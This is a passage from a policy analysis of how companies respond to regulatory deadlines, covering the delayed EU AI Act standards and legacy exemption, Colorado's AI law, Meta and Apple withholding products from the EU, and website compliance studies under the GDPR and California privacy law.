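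Opposition to the delay came mainly from outside the industry. About 50 campaign groups and experts wrote to the Commission in July 2025 to defend the timetable, and in November more than 120 organisations, including trade unions, opposed the wider package of changes to EU digital law. No large AI developer appears to have campaigned against the postponement. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the July letter from European companies, but this is little evidence of their views, since neither company is European.

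Among AI developers, Mistral asked for the delay in its own name, Google, Meta and Amazon belonged to a trade association that asked for it, and none opposed it. An association's position does not show how hard each member pushed. Model developers had less at stake than the public argument suggested, because the high-risk duties fall mainly on the company that sells a hiring or credit-scoring system, and that company is often not the one that developed the model. Many of the businesses that gained from the delay were users of AI, or banks and manufacturers that build it into their own services and products. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported on the relief among banks.

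### Whether industry caused the lateness

A company that sits on the committee and also lobbies for a later deadline may have a reason to work slowly, because it could then cite the missing standard as grounds for delay. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources accuse large companies of pushing for light standards that are hard to enforce, but its evidence does not show that they deliberately held up the work. Even a company that wants a weak standard has a reason to want it finished, because it gains the presumption of compliance only when the Commission lists the text.

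The timetable explains much of the delay without any sabotage. European standards take six years on average, which the Commission hopes to cut to four under plans described in The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission allowed 23 months for the AI standards, and the committee spent the first 13 working towards a law that Parliament and Council had not yet adopted. If the logging standard appears in May 2027, it will have taken four years from May 2023, longer than the Commission allowed but two years less than average.

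The subject was also unusually hard. A dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, two months before the first deadline, and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, what each standard should cover and how the standards fitted together. The committee was still rearranging them later, and between November 2025 and July 2026 it split a single standard on logging, transparency and human oversight into three.

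Seeking consensus also takes time. In November 2025 the group writing the risk management standard was still working clause by clause through requests to reconsider points it had already discussed. Any participant can slow a draft this way, including a consumer group that thinks it too weak. The same working group agreed unanimously on the quality management draft, so the procedure does not always cause long delays. A shortage of people to write the drafts probably contributed too, since the board responded by assigning small groups of already active experts to the late drafts and stopping the committee from taking on unrelated projects.

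Industry may have contributed to the delay by preferring international standards. Hallensleben said that global companies wanted European standards to stay as close to them as possible. One candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission ruled it out for the Act's quality management duty because it covers risks to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. Experts lost some of the time they spent trying to reuse such texts, though borrowing from an existing standard is a common way to save time.

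The evidence therefore better supports ambition and a poor schedule as the causes of the delay, which companies used but probably did not create. Testing this properly would require knowing who filed which objections and how long each took to resolve. That information is in the minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory requested but did not get.

### The arguments over postponement

The case for delay is strongest for a small company. Without a standard, it would have had to decide what counts as adequate accuracy or acceptable risk, pay for tests, and perhaps repeat them a year later. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing, for *European AI Standards*, which calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance. National authorities were late as well, so applying the rules on time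 might have produced a lot of paperwork that nobody was ready to check.

However, the standards are voluntary, so companies could have complied by their own methods. The Commission could also have written "common specifications", which the Act allows as a substitute when standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Lawmakers had alternatives to moving the date, but each required the Commission's own staff to settle quickly questions the committee had worked on for years.

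The delay penalised companies that had prepared. If a company spent 10 units of money to be ready by August 2026 and could otherwise have earned 8% a year on it, the sixteen-month delay cost it about 1.1 units, plus any sales it lost to cheaper rivals that had waited. The delay may have a larger effect on how companies treat the next deadline. A company that saw the date move in 2026 will reasonably think it might move again, and in the earlier worked example even moderate doubt about the deadline makes waiting more attractive.

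Later deadlines make people who apply for jobs or loans wait longer for the Act's protection. Discrimination law and the GDPR still protect them, but those laws do not require a developer to test its system for bias before selling it. A later start also lets more systems reach the market in time to qualify for the exemption for existing products.

Some critics of the Act were also dissatisfied with the result. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the law demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes, which only gave Brussels more time. On this view, better standards would not solve the problem, and the argument for another delay will return in 2027 whether or not the standards are ready.

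### Colorado's repeated changes

Colorado's lawmakers also moved a deadline, although they were not waiting for a standards committee. The Colorado AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that help decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and those businesses also had to carry out impact assessments. The duties were to apply from 1 February 2026.

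Colorado's attorney general had not issued the detailed rules that the Act allowed, but the Act itself referred companies to existing frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that the European Commission had found unsuitable. Companies in Colorado still asked for more time, although they had these frameworks to work from.

Polis had doubts about the Act from the start and urged lawmakers to revise it before it took effect. A bill to do so failed in May 2025. That August he called a special session, mainly about the state budget, and lawmakers tried again. They came close to a compromise under which developers would have shared liability with the businesses that use their systems, but technology companies and their trade associations objected. The Act's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, then cut his bill so that it did little more than delay the Act until 30 June 2026.

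The dispute divided businesses differently from the one in Brussels. Businesses that buy AI systems wanted developers to take more of the responsibility, and developers wanted to take less. Both could accept a delay, so that was the easiest measure to pass once the compromise had failed.

In April 2026 xAI sued to block the Act, arguing that it violated the company's freedom of speech, and the US Justice Department joined the case on the company's side. The following month lawmakers repealed the Act and replaced it with a narrower law that applies from 1 January 2027. The new law keeps duties to tell people about automated decisions and give them a route to human review, but drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. The lawsuit cannot have been the only cause, since a working group convened by Polis had already published a draft replacement in March.

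A company that had written its impact assessments in time for February 2026 had prepared for a duty that never applied.

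## Launching before the rules apply, or holding products back

Article 111 of the AI Act gives products already on the EU market either extra time to comply or an exemption that may never end, depending on the product. Legislators often include such a legacy clause so that companies do not have to rebuild what they have already sold. But the clause also gives a company with an unfinished product a reason to release it before the cut-off date.

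### Extra time for models, an exemption for high-risk systems

Launching a general-purpose model early only gives its provider more time to comply. If the model was on the market before 2 August 2025, the provider has until 2 August 2027. The provider of a newer model has to comply from the day of release.

A high-risk system that is on the market before its cut-off date is exempt from the Act's high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act*, a law firm's analysis of the original text, points out that product-safety law usually sets a later but fixed date after which companies can no longer sell non-compliant products. The firm found no convincing reason to give old high-risk systems an open-ended exemption when old general-purpose models get only a delay.

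The exemption does not cover the Act's prohibitions, which apply to systems of any age. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes.

The original cut-off for high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, the day the duties for them were due to begin. When lawmakers agreed to postpone the duties because the standards were late, commentators disagreed about whether the cut-off would move too. In May 2026, before the final text was published, the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions warned that the cut-off might stay the same. In that case, a system launched on 3 August 2026 would have missed the exemption, even though the duties would not begin for another sixteen months.

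In the final text of the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union moved the cut-off from a fixed date to the day the high-risk rules start to apply. That day is 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Two law firms, Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) and SRD Rechtsanwälte in *Digital Omnibus AI*, read the text the same way.

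The European Union also explained in the preamble that the date of the first sale determines whether the new duties apply. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the cut-off can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting those duties. For example, a developer could sell its hiring software to one customer in November 2027 and to hundreds more in the 2030s. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) noted that the Commission's proposal departed significantly from the approach to hardware, where each item must normally meet the rules in force when it reaches the market.

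The value of the exemption depends on what counts as a significant change. Hogan Lovells explain that the Act links the term to unplanned changes that affect a system's logic, algorithms or other key design decisions. The Omnibus did not define the term more precisely. A company that retrains its hiring tool every year could argue that it had planned the retraining from the start, but a strict regulator could disagree.

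Model providers faced a similar question about whether a modified version of an old model would share the old model's extra time. In *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), published a month before the duties began, the law firm Simmons & Simmons thought it should, since a company can hardly document a small change to a model that has no documentation itself. Commission guidelines issued later that month treat a provider's own further work on a model as part of the same model, as long as it builds on the same large training run. An update with a new version number may therefore keep the 2027 deadline.

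### Who gains from an early launch

Critics warned about the incentive while the Omnibus was still under negotiation. In Soares (2026), *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision "a loophole". He said it encouraged companies to launch early, especially with the riskiest systems, because those carry the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, said that a hiring system launched before 2 December 2027, for example, "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory predicted that companies would race to market before the end of 2027.

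These predictions fit some products much better than others. Suppose compliance costs 10 units to set up and 1 unit a year to maintain. A company that launches a hiring system just before the cut-off and sells it unchanged for eight years avoids the whole cost of 18 units (10 + 8 × 1).

Now suppose that a frontier model has the same compliance costs. Its developer released it just before 2 August 2025 and replaced it a year later, before the old model's extended deadline. The replacement had to comply from its first day. Much of the set-up work, such as writing a copyright policy and building a process for reporting incidents, serves every model the company makes. If that shared work accounts for 8 of the 10, the developer only postponed it by a year. It then saved about 3.6 rather than the full 11: 2 on work specific to the old model, 1 on maintenance, and about 0.6 in interest on the postponed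 8, at 8% a year.

| Product launched just before its cut-off | Compliance cost avoided |
|---|---|
| Hiring system, unchanged for eight years | 18 |
| Hiring system, significantly redesigned after three years | About 5 |
| Frontier model, replaced after one year | About 3.6 |

The saving depends heavily on leaving the design unchanged. As the middle row shows, a company that redesigns its system after three years saves three years of maintenance but still has to pay the 10. If keeping an outdated product loses the company more than 2.25 a year in sales (18 divided by eight), the exemption is not worth keeping.

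That makes an eight-year exemption less likely for newer products. Many recent hiring tools run on another company's general-purpose model, and developers often retire their models within a few years. The tool's maker must then switch models, which a regulator might well regard as a significant change. A credit-scoring formula that a bank has used for a decade is more likely to keep its exemption for long. Customers may also insist on a compliant product, as some vendors already expect.

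Even if no company rushes to launch, the Omnibus has increased the number of exempt systems. A developer that always planned to launch in early 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable but now qualifies for the exemption. So Vranken's other prediction, that many systems launched before December 2027 will never have to comply, does not depend on companies rushing.

### Whether developers acted on the incentive

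No study appears to have measured whether AI companies brought launches forward because of Article 111. It is too early to measure this for high-risk systems, because the first cut-off is still a year away. Public legal advice does not recommend launching early. For example, Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) suggests that businesses use the postponement to finish their compliance work. But a law firm is unlikely to advertise a loophole in a public briefing, so this is weak evidence of what it tells clients in private.

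The cut-off for general-purpose models has passed, and several well-known models came out close to it.

| Date in 2025 | Release | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Grok 4 | xAI |
| 11 July | Kimi K2 | Moonshot |
| 28 July | GLM-4.5 | Z.ai |
| 1 August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google |
| 5 August | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic |
| 5 August | gpt-oss | OpenAI |
| 7 August | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| 21 August | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek |

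The release dates don't clearly show that developers rushed to launch before 2 August. Four models came out in the weeks before the cut-off, including one from Google on the last day, but four more followed in the three weeks after it. Developers were releasing models at this pace all year, and they watch each other's launches closely. Google's release was also a slower, more thorough version of a model already on the market, so it may not have needed to come out before the cut-off.

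The later releases are better evidence. OpenAI launched GPT-5, its most important model of the year, five days after the cut-off. If it had cared about getting two more years to comply, it could probably have offered the model to a few European customers a week earlier. Anthropic could probably have done the same with Opus 4.1, although that was an update of a model from May and may have kept the older model's deadline. Some developers may still have hurried, but these launches suggest that the clause mattered little to at least one large developer, as one would expect from the small saving in the example.

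Launch dates alone cannot show why a company chose them. A researcher would also need to know when each developer originally planned to launch, or to compare products that could gain from the exemption with similar ones that could not. The high-risk rules may allow such a comparison. If companies respond to the clause, EU launches of hiring and credit-scoring systems should cluster in late 2027, while launches of similar products elsewhere, or of AI systems outside the high-risk list, should not.

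### A measured rush among forest owners

Researchers have measured this kind of response in American forestry. The red-cockaded woodpecker, which the US government classed as endangered until 2024, nests in old pine trees. The Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to damage the bird's habitat, so a landowner may lose the right to cut timber once the woodpeckers move in. The owner can prevent this by cutting the pines before they are old enough to attract the birds.

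Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether landowners cut their trees early to avoid the restrictions. They used data from 1984 to 1990 on more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina, and compared plots near known woodpecker colonies with plots further away. Owners of plots closer to the woodpeckers were more likely to harvest, and they cut their trees at a younger age. Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, estimated that landowners were 25% more likely to cut if they knew or believed there were woodpeckers within a mile.

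The restrictions made the habitat they were meant to protect less likely to survive. The evidence for this is persuasive because the same law covered the whole state, but the risk of being restricted varied from plot to plot. A general change in timber prices would not explain that pattern, though owners near the birds could have differed in other ways.

An AI developer cannot get ahead of a law as easily as a landowner can. A landowner can sell young timber at a lower price, but a hiring system released six months early may not work, and its faults could drive away customers or lead to a discrimination lawsuit. The forestry studies show that people do act to get ahead of a legal restriction, but because of this difference, they are a poor basis for estimating how many AI companies will.

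### Meta's assistant and multimodal models

A company can also hold a product back from the EU. But it can then miss the exemption in Article 111, which depends on when the product was first sold on the EU market. If a company sells a hiring system in America from 2026 but brings it to Europe only in 2028, it has to comply in full.

Companies usually blame EU law for their delays, and in the best-known AI cases they have blamed data protection or competition law rather than the AI Act.

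| Product | Law the company blamed | Wait in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI assistant | GDPR | Nine months (June 2024 to March 2025) |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Mainly GDPR | No licence for EU companies from September 2024, with the exclusion repeated in April 2025 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Digital Markets Act | Five months (October 2024 to March 2025) |
| Live Translation on AirPods | Digital Markets Act | Three months (September to December 2025) |
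| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Digital Markets Act | Still absent in November 2026 |

Meta wanted to train its models on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram. In June 2024 the Irish data protection authority, which supervises Meta in the EU, asked it to delay the training. Meta then paused the European launch of its assistant, saying that without local data it could offer only a "second-rate experience". The European data protection authorities issued a joint opinion on AI models in December 2024, and Meta launched the assistant in the EU in March 2025.

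Uncertainty explains part of this delay. A regulator had asked Meta to stop, and it was unclear what the GDPR allowed. But the version Meta launched in March 2025 still did not use data from its EU users. Meta could therefore have offered the assistant without settling the dispute, and its earlier statement looks at least partly like an attempt to pressure the regulator.

In July 2024 Meta also said it would keep its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, out of the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. It again complained mainly about training data and the GDPR. Yet it planned to release the models in the United Kingdom, whose data protection law is almost the same. This suggests that Meta worried more about how EU regulators would apply the law than about its text.

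Meta had particular reason to be cautious, because it could not have recalled its openly published Llama models if a regulator later objected. But it also used the models' absence from Europe to put pressure on regulators. In September 2024, days before Meta released the models elsewhere, its chief executive and other business leaders signed an open letter warning that Europe would miss out on such technology unless regulators made faster and clearer decisions about data. Both explanations therefore have support, and they are compatible, since a company that is truly unsure of the law has good reason to say so publicly.

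### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

Apple's disputes concern the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest online platforms, which the law calls gatekeepers. If Apple gives its own assistant access to a feature of the iPhone's operating system, the DMA requires it to give rival assistants equivalent access. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* says that this requirement does not prohibit any launch and that gatekeepers alone decide whether to bring a product to Europe.

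In June 2024 Apple said that uncertainty about the DMA would keep Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, off European iPhones that year. American users got the first features in October 2024, and EU users got them in March 2025. Apple evidently did not need the Commission's detailed decisions on access to the iPhone to commit to a launch, because it announced the spring date in October and the Commission adopted those decisions in March. The March update also added German, French, Italian and Spanish, so many Europeans would have waited until then for a version in their own language anyway.

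Apple launched Live Translation, which lets people hear a translated conversation through its earphones, three months late. It said it needed extra engineering work to give other companies' devices the access that the DMA requires. This delay came from the ordinary work of complying with a known duty. But Apple also used the delay politically, listing it in September 2025 among the harms it attributed to the DMA while calling for the law's repeal.

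On 8 June 2026, Apple presented Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant, and announced that it would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, noted that Apple gave no EU release date this time.

According to Quartz (2026), Apple objected on security grounds, arguing that the Commission's reading of the DMA would give any rival assistant deep access to messages, purchases and files without the safeguards Apple considers essential. It proposed giving rivals comparable capabilities through an intermediate layer, the Trusted System Agent, which it wanted to introduce over 18 months. The Commission refused. In ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described the 18 months as a request for an exemption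 that would have left Siri AI without equal competition on the iPhone.

The two accounts may describe the same proposal, but outsiders cannot check. *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI" and the "Trusted System Agent"* is a request on the website AsktheEU for the Commission's correspondence with Apple. The Commission's competition department refused it.

The list of devices due to get Siri AI in the EU supports Apple's claim that the DMA caused the delay on the iPhone. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, Apple promised the feature to EU users of the Mac and Vision Pro. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) explains that the DMA's gatekeeper duties do not cover those devices' operating systems. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to the Mac as much as to the iPhone, so neither can explain why Apple delayed Siri AI on one and not the other.

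It is harder to tell whether Apple was unsure of the law or bargaining over it, because either would lead it to withhold the assistant only where the DMA applies. Markeviciute (2026), in *The EU's Digital Markets Act*, sides partly with the companies, arguing that the Commission judges each proposed solution flexibly as it goes along, which many technology firms call "moving goalposts". She also writes that a growing number of companies are delaying or withholding services in the EU, but gives examples rather than a count.

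By June 2026, however, Apple had been negotiating for months and knew that the Commission would not accept its plan. This was more a disagreement about what the law should require than doubt about what it does require. Apple's conduct is also consistent with bargaining. *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* (Nicolas, 2026) found the delay less remarkable than the unusually sharp press release, and reported that critics saw it as deliberate pressure on the EU. Three weeks later, Apple's Tim Cook discussed the matter with Commissioner Virkkunen in a video call, according to *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026).

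A third possibility is that Siri AI was simply unfinished and Apple found it convenient to blame the EU, as mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), a German blog post from November, suspects. Many languages were still missing from the test version, and the blog expects a European launch in spring 2027. This would not explain why Apple promised the assistant to European Mac users, but Apple may have had less to lose by delaying an unfinished product. mobiFlip also points out that Google offers Gemini in the EU without certain extras, so Apple could perhaps have launched a reduced version.

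Companies rarely blame the AI Act when they hold products back, partly because its fines are lower and its enforcement starts later than under the DMA and the GDPR. A gatekeeper that breaches the DMA risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches. The maximum is 4% under the GDPR and 3% for model providers under the AI Act. Regulators could already enforce the DMA and the GDPR when Meta and Apple held these products back, whereas the AI Office could not fine a model provider until August 2026. If companies start to withhold models because of the AI Act, the first clear cases should appear after that month.

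## When companies begin to comply with data protection law

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and gave companies until 25 May 2018 to comply. Regulators could punish breaches from that day. Researchers could watch from outside as companies prepared, because anyone can read a website's privacy policy and count its trackers. In California, by contrast, businesses had to obey the state's privacy act before the state had finished its regulations. The regulations on automated decisions, which affect AI directly, were not finished until 2025.

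### European websites around the deadline

Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, followed the 500 most visited websites in each of the EU's 28 member states, 6,759 different sites in all. They scanned the sites twelve times between January and October 2018 and took older versions of the privacy policies from the Internet Archive. This gave them 112,041 policies.

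To see when a policy had changed, they divided the number of sentences that two versions shared by the number of distinct sentences across both. A policy of 50 sentences that gained 10 and lost none would score 50/60, or about 0.83. An unchanged policy would score 1.

Half of the sites updated their policies in the month before the deadline. More than 60% had made no change in 2016 or 2017, although the text of the law was final by then. The 60% figure is less certain because the comparison for each of those years uses only about 800 archived policies. After the deadline, between the end of May and the end of June, 118 sites made their first update since early 2016.

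| Measure | January 2018 | After 25 May 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with a privacy policy | 79.6% | 84.5% |
| Sites with a cookie notice | 46.1% | 62.1% |
| Policies that mention "legitimate interest" | 7% | 19.2% |
| Tracking services per site | 3.5 | No significant change |

Compliance activity largely stopped after the deadline. The share of sites with cookie notices, which tell visitors that the site stores small tracking files on their devices, rose by 16 percentage points between January and the end of May, but by only 1.1 points between June and November. Of the 1,281 sites that had no privacy policy in January, 931 still had none at the end of May.

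Tracking hardly changed. Companies other than the site owners, such as advertisers, set about 5.4 cookies per site just before and just after the deadline. Degeling and colleagues found 146 sites that had stopped using advertising or tracking services and 37 that now waited for visitors to consent first. The Washington Post and Forbes were among the sites that made notable changes.

The new policies were also longer, averaging 3,603 words in late May compared with 2,145 in March 2016. In *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR*, Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues (2018) examined whether the extra text told people more. They used software to compare 6,278 English-language policies from inside and outside the EU, using one version of each from before the deadline and one from after.

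The policies covered more subjects. Coverage of how long companies keep data, for example, improved by 52% in the EU set and by 31% in the worldwide set. But on seven requirements drawn from guidance by the British data protection authority, an average of 15.1% of the EU policies improved and 10.3% got worse. About a quarter of the EU policies became more specific about the companies' practices, and almost as many became less specific. Linden and colleagues concluded that many policies still did not meet several key requirements.

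### Why documents changed before practices

A lawyer can rewrite a privacy policy in a few days without changing the rest of the business, whereas a site that removes its trackers may lose advertising income. A missing policy is also easy for a regulator or competitor to notice. Under the Volcker Rule, banks similarly closed their proprietary trading desks before they reduced the underlying bets.

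The law was also clearer about documents. The GDPR lists what companies must tell people, including the purposes of the processing, its legal basis and people's rights. It was less clear about whether a site needed consent to analyse its visitors' behaviour or could rely on its own "legitimate interest". The share of privacy policies that mentioned legitimate interest almost tripled in early 2018, while the share that mentioned consent rose only from 28% to 29.2%, so some companies had probably found a legal justification for what they already did.

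Even companies that wanted to comply faced technical obstacles. For security reasons, browsers do not let a website delete cookies that another company has set. If a visitor withdraws consent, the site therefore depends on the advertiser to offer a way to opt out, and not every advertiser is willing to do so. Degeling and colleagues examined 28 common tools for cookie notices and found that many lacked functions that valid consent requires.

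Unclear law and awkward technology only partly explain why sites did not comply. European data protection authorities had said that a person does not consent merely by continuing to use a service, yet most sites still set cookies first and left visitors to opt out. One online marketing site had installed an elaborate consent tool but classified all its cookies as strictly necessary, so visitors had nothing to choose.

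### What web studies cannot see

A policy published in May 2018 may have been the last step in two years of work. A company has to find out what data it holds, and may have to renegotiate contracts with suppliers, before it can describe its practices accurately. It also has a reason to hold back a finished policy until the deadline, because the policy tells customers about rights they can then start to use. The rush of policies in May is therefore weak evidence that companies only began to prepare then.

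The policies contain a little evidence of work inside the companies. The share that mentioned a data protection officer, the person who oversees a company's compliance, rose by about nine percentage points between January and May. Some of these companies had presumably just appointed one, though others may only have named an existing officer for the first time.

The figures on tracking are better evidence of delay. A company that had spent two years preparing to ask for consent would have had little reason to keep tracking people without it after 25 May. But these figures cover only what happens in a visitor's browser, not whether a company deleted old records or what advertisers did with the data they received.

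### The right to refuse a sale in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 applied from January 2020, and the state could enforce it from 1 July. The first regulations under it took effect on 14 August, so for six weeks a business could face enforcement before the detailed rules were finished.

The act gave people the right to stop a business from selling their personal information. Part of what businesses had to do needed no further explanation, because the statute required a "clear and conspicuous" link on the homepage titled "Do Not Sell My Personal Information". The meaning of "sale" was more contentious, because many sites pass data about their visitors to advertising companies without receiving money for it directly.

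For *(Un)clear and (In)conspicuous* (2020), O'Connor, Siebel and colleagues checked the 500 most visited American websites in the first two weeks of July 2020. They repeated the check in early 2021 for a later version of the paper.

| What the site told visitors | July 2020 | January–February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| It sells personal information | 207 | 228 |
| It does not sell personal information | 116 | 207 |
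| Nothing specific | 163 | 55 |

Many sites thus took a public position on selling data only after enforcement began, and most of them denied doing so. Some of these denials were no doubt true. But O'Connor and colleagues found companies that, contrary to the prevailing view, did not count giving data to advertising trackers as a sale. A company that defined a sale this narrowly could comply just by adding a sentence to its privacy policy.

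In July 2020, 97% of the sites that disclosed selling data offered some way to refuse, and 84% had a link for this on the homepage. These rates overstate the industry's compliance because they cover only sites whose owners had already responded to the law by disclosing sales. Some of the 163 sites that didn't state whether they sold data were probably selling it too.

The sites that complied often chose the least noticeable method. Only 18 of the 500 used a banner, while most of the others put a link on the homepage, often at the bottom. Many then asked people to fill in a form or follow further instructions. In experiments with 4,357 Californian users, people were significantly less likely to refuse the sale of their data if they saw only a link than if they saw a banner, and extra steps discouraged them further. Because the statute required a link, a site that offered only a link could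 still say it had followed the text.

In November 2020, California voters removed some of the doubt about trackers by approving Proposition 24, which extended the right of refusal to "sharing" data for targeted advertising.

### California's regulations on automated decisions

Proposition 24 also created the California Privacy Protection Agency and told it to write regulations giving people a right to information about automated decision-making and a right to opt out of it. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the agency completed some other regulations in 2023 and left this more complicated subject for later. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Administrative Law adopted regulations under California Consumer Privacy Act* records that the agency published a draft on 27 November 2023.

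The early drafts covered a lot of software. In its *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), the agency included any technology that used personal information to carry out a decision, replace human decision-making or "substantially facilitate" it. A program that scored job applicants could be covered even if a manager made the final choice. The law firm Fisher Phillips lists three regulated uses: significant decisions about people, such as hiring; extensive profiling; and training the technology itself. Businesses would have had to notify people in advance, usually let them opt out, and assess the risks to their privacy. The draft also required risk assessments for some AI training, including the training of models that could generate deepfakes.

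Google and Meta could have lost a lot, because the draft treated targeted advertising as extensive profiling. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech, Advertisers Fight California Privacy Rule Proposal* (2025) reported that technology and advertising associations were increasing their opposition. The California Chamber of Commerce argued on its website that voters had never given a privacy agency authority over AI. It added that Alastair Mactaggart, who had proposed the ballot measure and now sat on the agency's board, also thought the draft exceeded the agency's powers.

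In February 2025, eighteen state legislators made the same argument in *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), a letter on the California Legislature's letterhead. They cited the agency's estimates that the whole package, which also included cybersecurity audits, would cost $3.5 billion and eliminate 98,000 jobs in its first year. They did not mention that the agency also expected a gain of 233,000 jobs by the tenth year. Jacqui Irwin, the letter's lead signatory, confirmed in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025) that the Chamber of Commerce had drafted it.

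Nearly 30 unions and privacy groups wrote in April to defend the draft. About a week later, Governor Gavin Newsom sided with its critics. In a letter obtained by the broadcaster KQED, he warned that the regulations could have "significant unintended consequences" and told the agency to stay within its mandate. In May the agency's board voted unanimously to narrow the rules.

| Subject | Draft of November 2024 | Text adopted in July 2025 |
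|---|---|---|
| Role of the technology | Replaces human decision-making or substantially facilitates it | Replaces or substantially replaces it |
| Significant decisions | Included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Finance, housing, education, work and healthcare |
| Targeted advertising based on profiles | Risk assessments and a right to opt out | Removed as a separate category |
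| Training | Risk assessments and a right to opt out | Risk assessments for certain uses only |
| Businesses covered by the rules on automated decisions | About 52,000 | 5,233 |

The agency also deleted the term "artificial intelligence" throughout. It explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that the regulations could still apply to AI that processes personal information.

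These changes are easier to link to lobbying than those to the EU Code, because the agency had to give its reasons. It wrote that it had narrowed the definition of automated decision-making in response to public comments, to bring it closer to other jurisdictions' laws and make compliance simpler "at this time". This explanation does not show whose comments mattered most. Businesses and their representatives had submitted 90% of the early comments, according to CalMatters' *California regulator weakens AI rules, giving Big Tech more leeway* (2025). But the board member who had led the drafting and the agency's executive director, both regarded as friendly to consumers, had also left in the preceding months.

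CalMatters reports that agency staff cut their estimate of first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million. These figures probably cover only the rules on automated decisions, since the legislators' figure for the whole package was much higher. Over ten years, the estimated direct cost of the package fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. Part of that reduction came from the agency's new assumption that existing law already required some of the cybersecurity work, rather than from weaker rules. The agency's estimate of first-year job losses, which the legislators had stressed, fell only from 98,000 to 92,000.

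The board adopted the final text by five votes to none on 24 July 2025. According to the IAPP, the industry group TechNet still considered it too broad, while the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, thought the rules on risk assessments had lost much of their substance. The state's Office of Administrative Law approved the regulations that September. *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) gives 1 January 2027 as the start of the duties on automated decisions, more than six years after the vote on Proposition 24.

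Most of the businesses concerned benefited from waiting. About 47,000 of those that the agency originally expected to regulate will have no duties under this part of the regulations. A business that is still covered can avoid these duties by giving the decision to a person who understands the software's output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to overrule the software. Supporters of stricter rules fear that employers will simply describe their software as advisory.

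### How much deadlines explain

European websites responded much more to the approaching deadline than to the law's adoption two years earlier. In California, the number of silent websites fell sharply in the first months of enforcement. But neither case shows whether companies respond mainly to the date a duty applies or to the date a regulator can punish them. Under the GDPR the two dates were the same. In California they were six months apart, but O'Connor and colleagues first surveyed sites in July 2020, so they could not tell whether a site had added its link in January or at the end of June. The distinction matters for providers of general-purpose AI models, who had duties for a year before the AI Office could fine them.

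Some technical practices changed around the deadline. The share of European sites that automatically used an encrypted connection rose from 59.9% in December 2017 to 80.2% in November 2018. It rose by 3.9 percentage points between early May and June, about twice the monthly average. Encryption was already spreading before the GDPR and does not reduce a site's advertising income, which may be why companies adopted it more readily than they gave up trackers.

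Other companies did not respond even after the deadline. *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (2024) looked at websites very likely to be subject to the act in 2023, three years after it first applied. Almost 30% still had no opt-out link. Of 148 sites without a link that were run by large American companies, 43 said they did not sell personal information and so may not have needed one. The researchers could find no section on the act or on opting out for another 41, and no privacy policy at all for five.

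## General-purpose AI duties in the year without enforcement

From 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2026, providers of general-purpose AI models had duties under the AI Act, but the European Commission could not fine them for a breach. That year helps show whether companies respond to the date a duty applies or to the date a regulator can punish them, which the privacy studies left open.

Outsiders cannot check compliance with most of these duties, because providers fulfil them through confidential documents. The exception is the training summary, a public account of training data that every provider must publish for a new model. Researchers looked for these summaries during the year and after it ended.

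### Notifications and private dialogues

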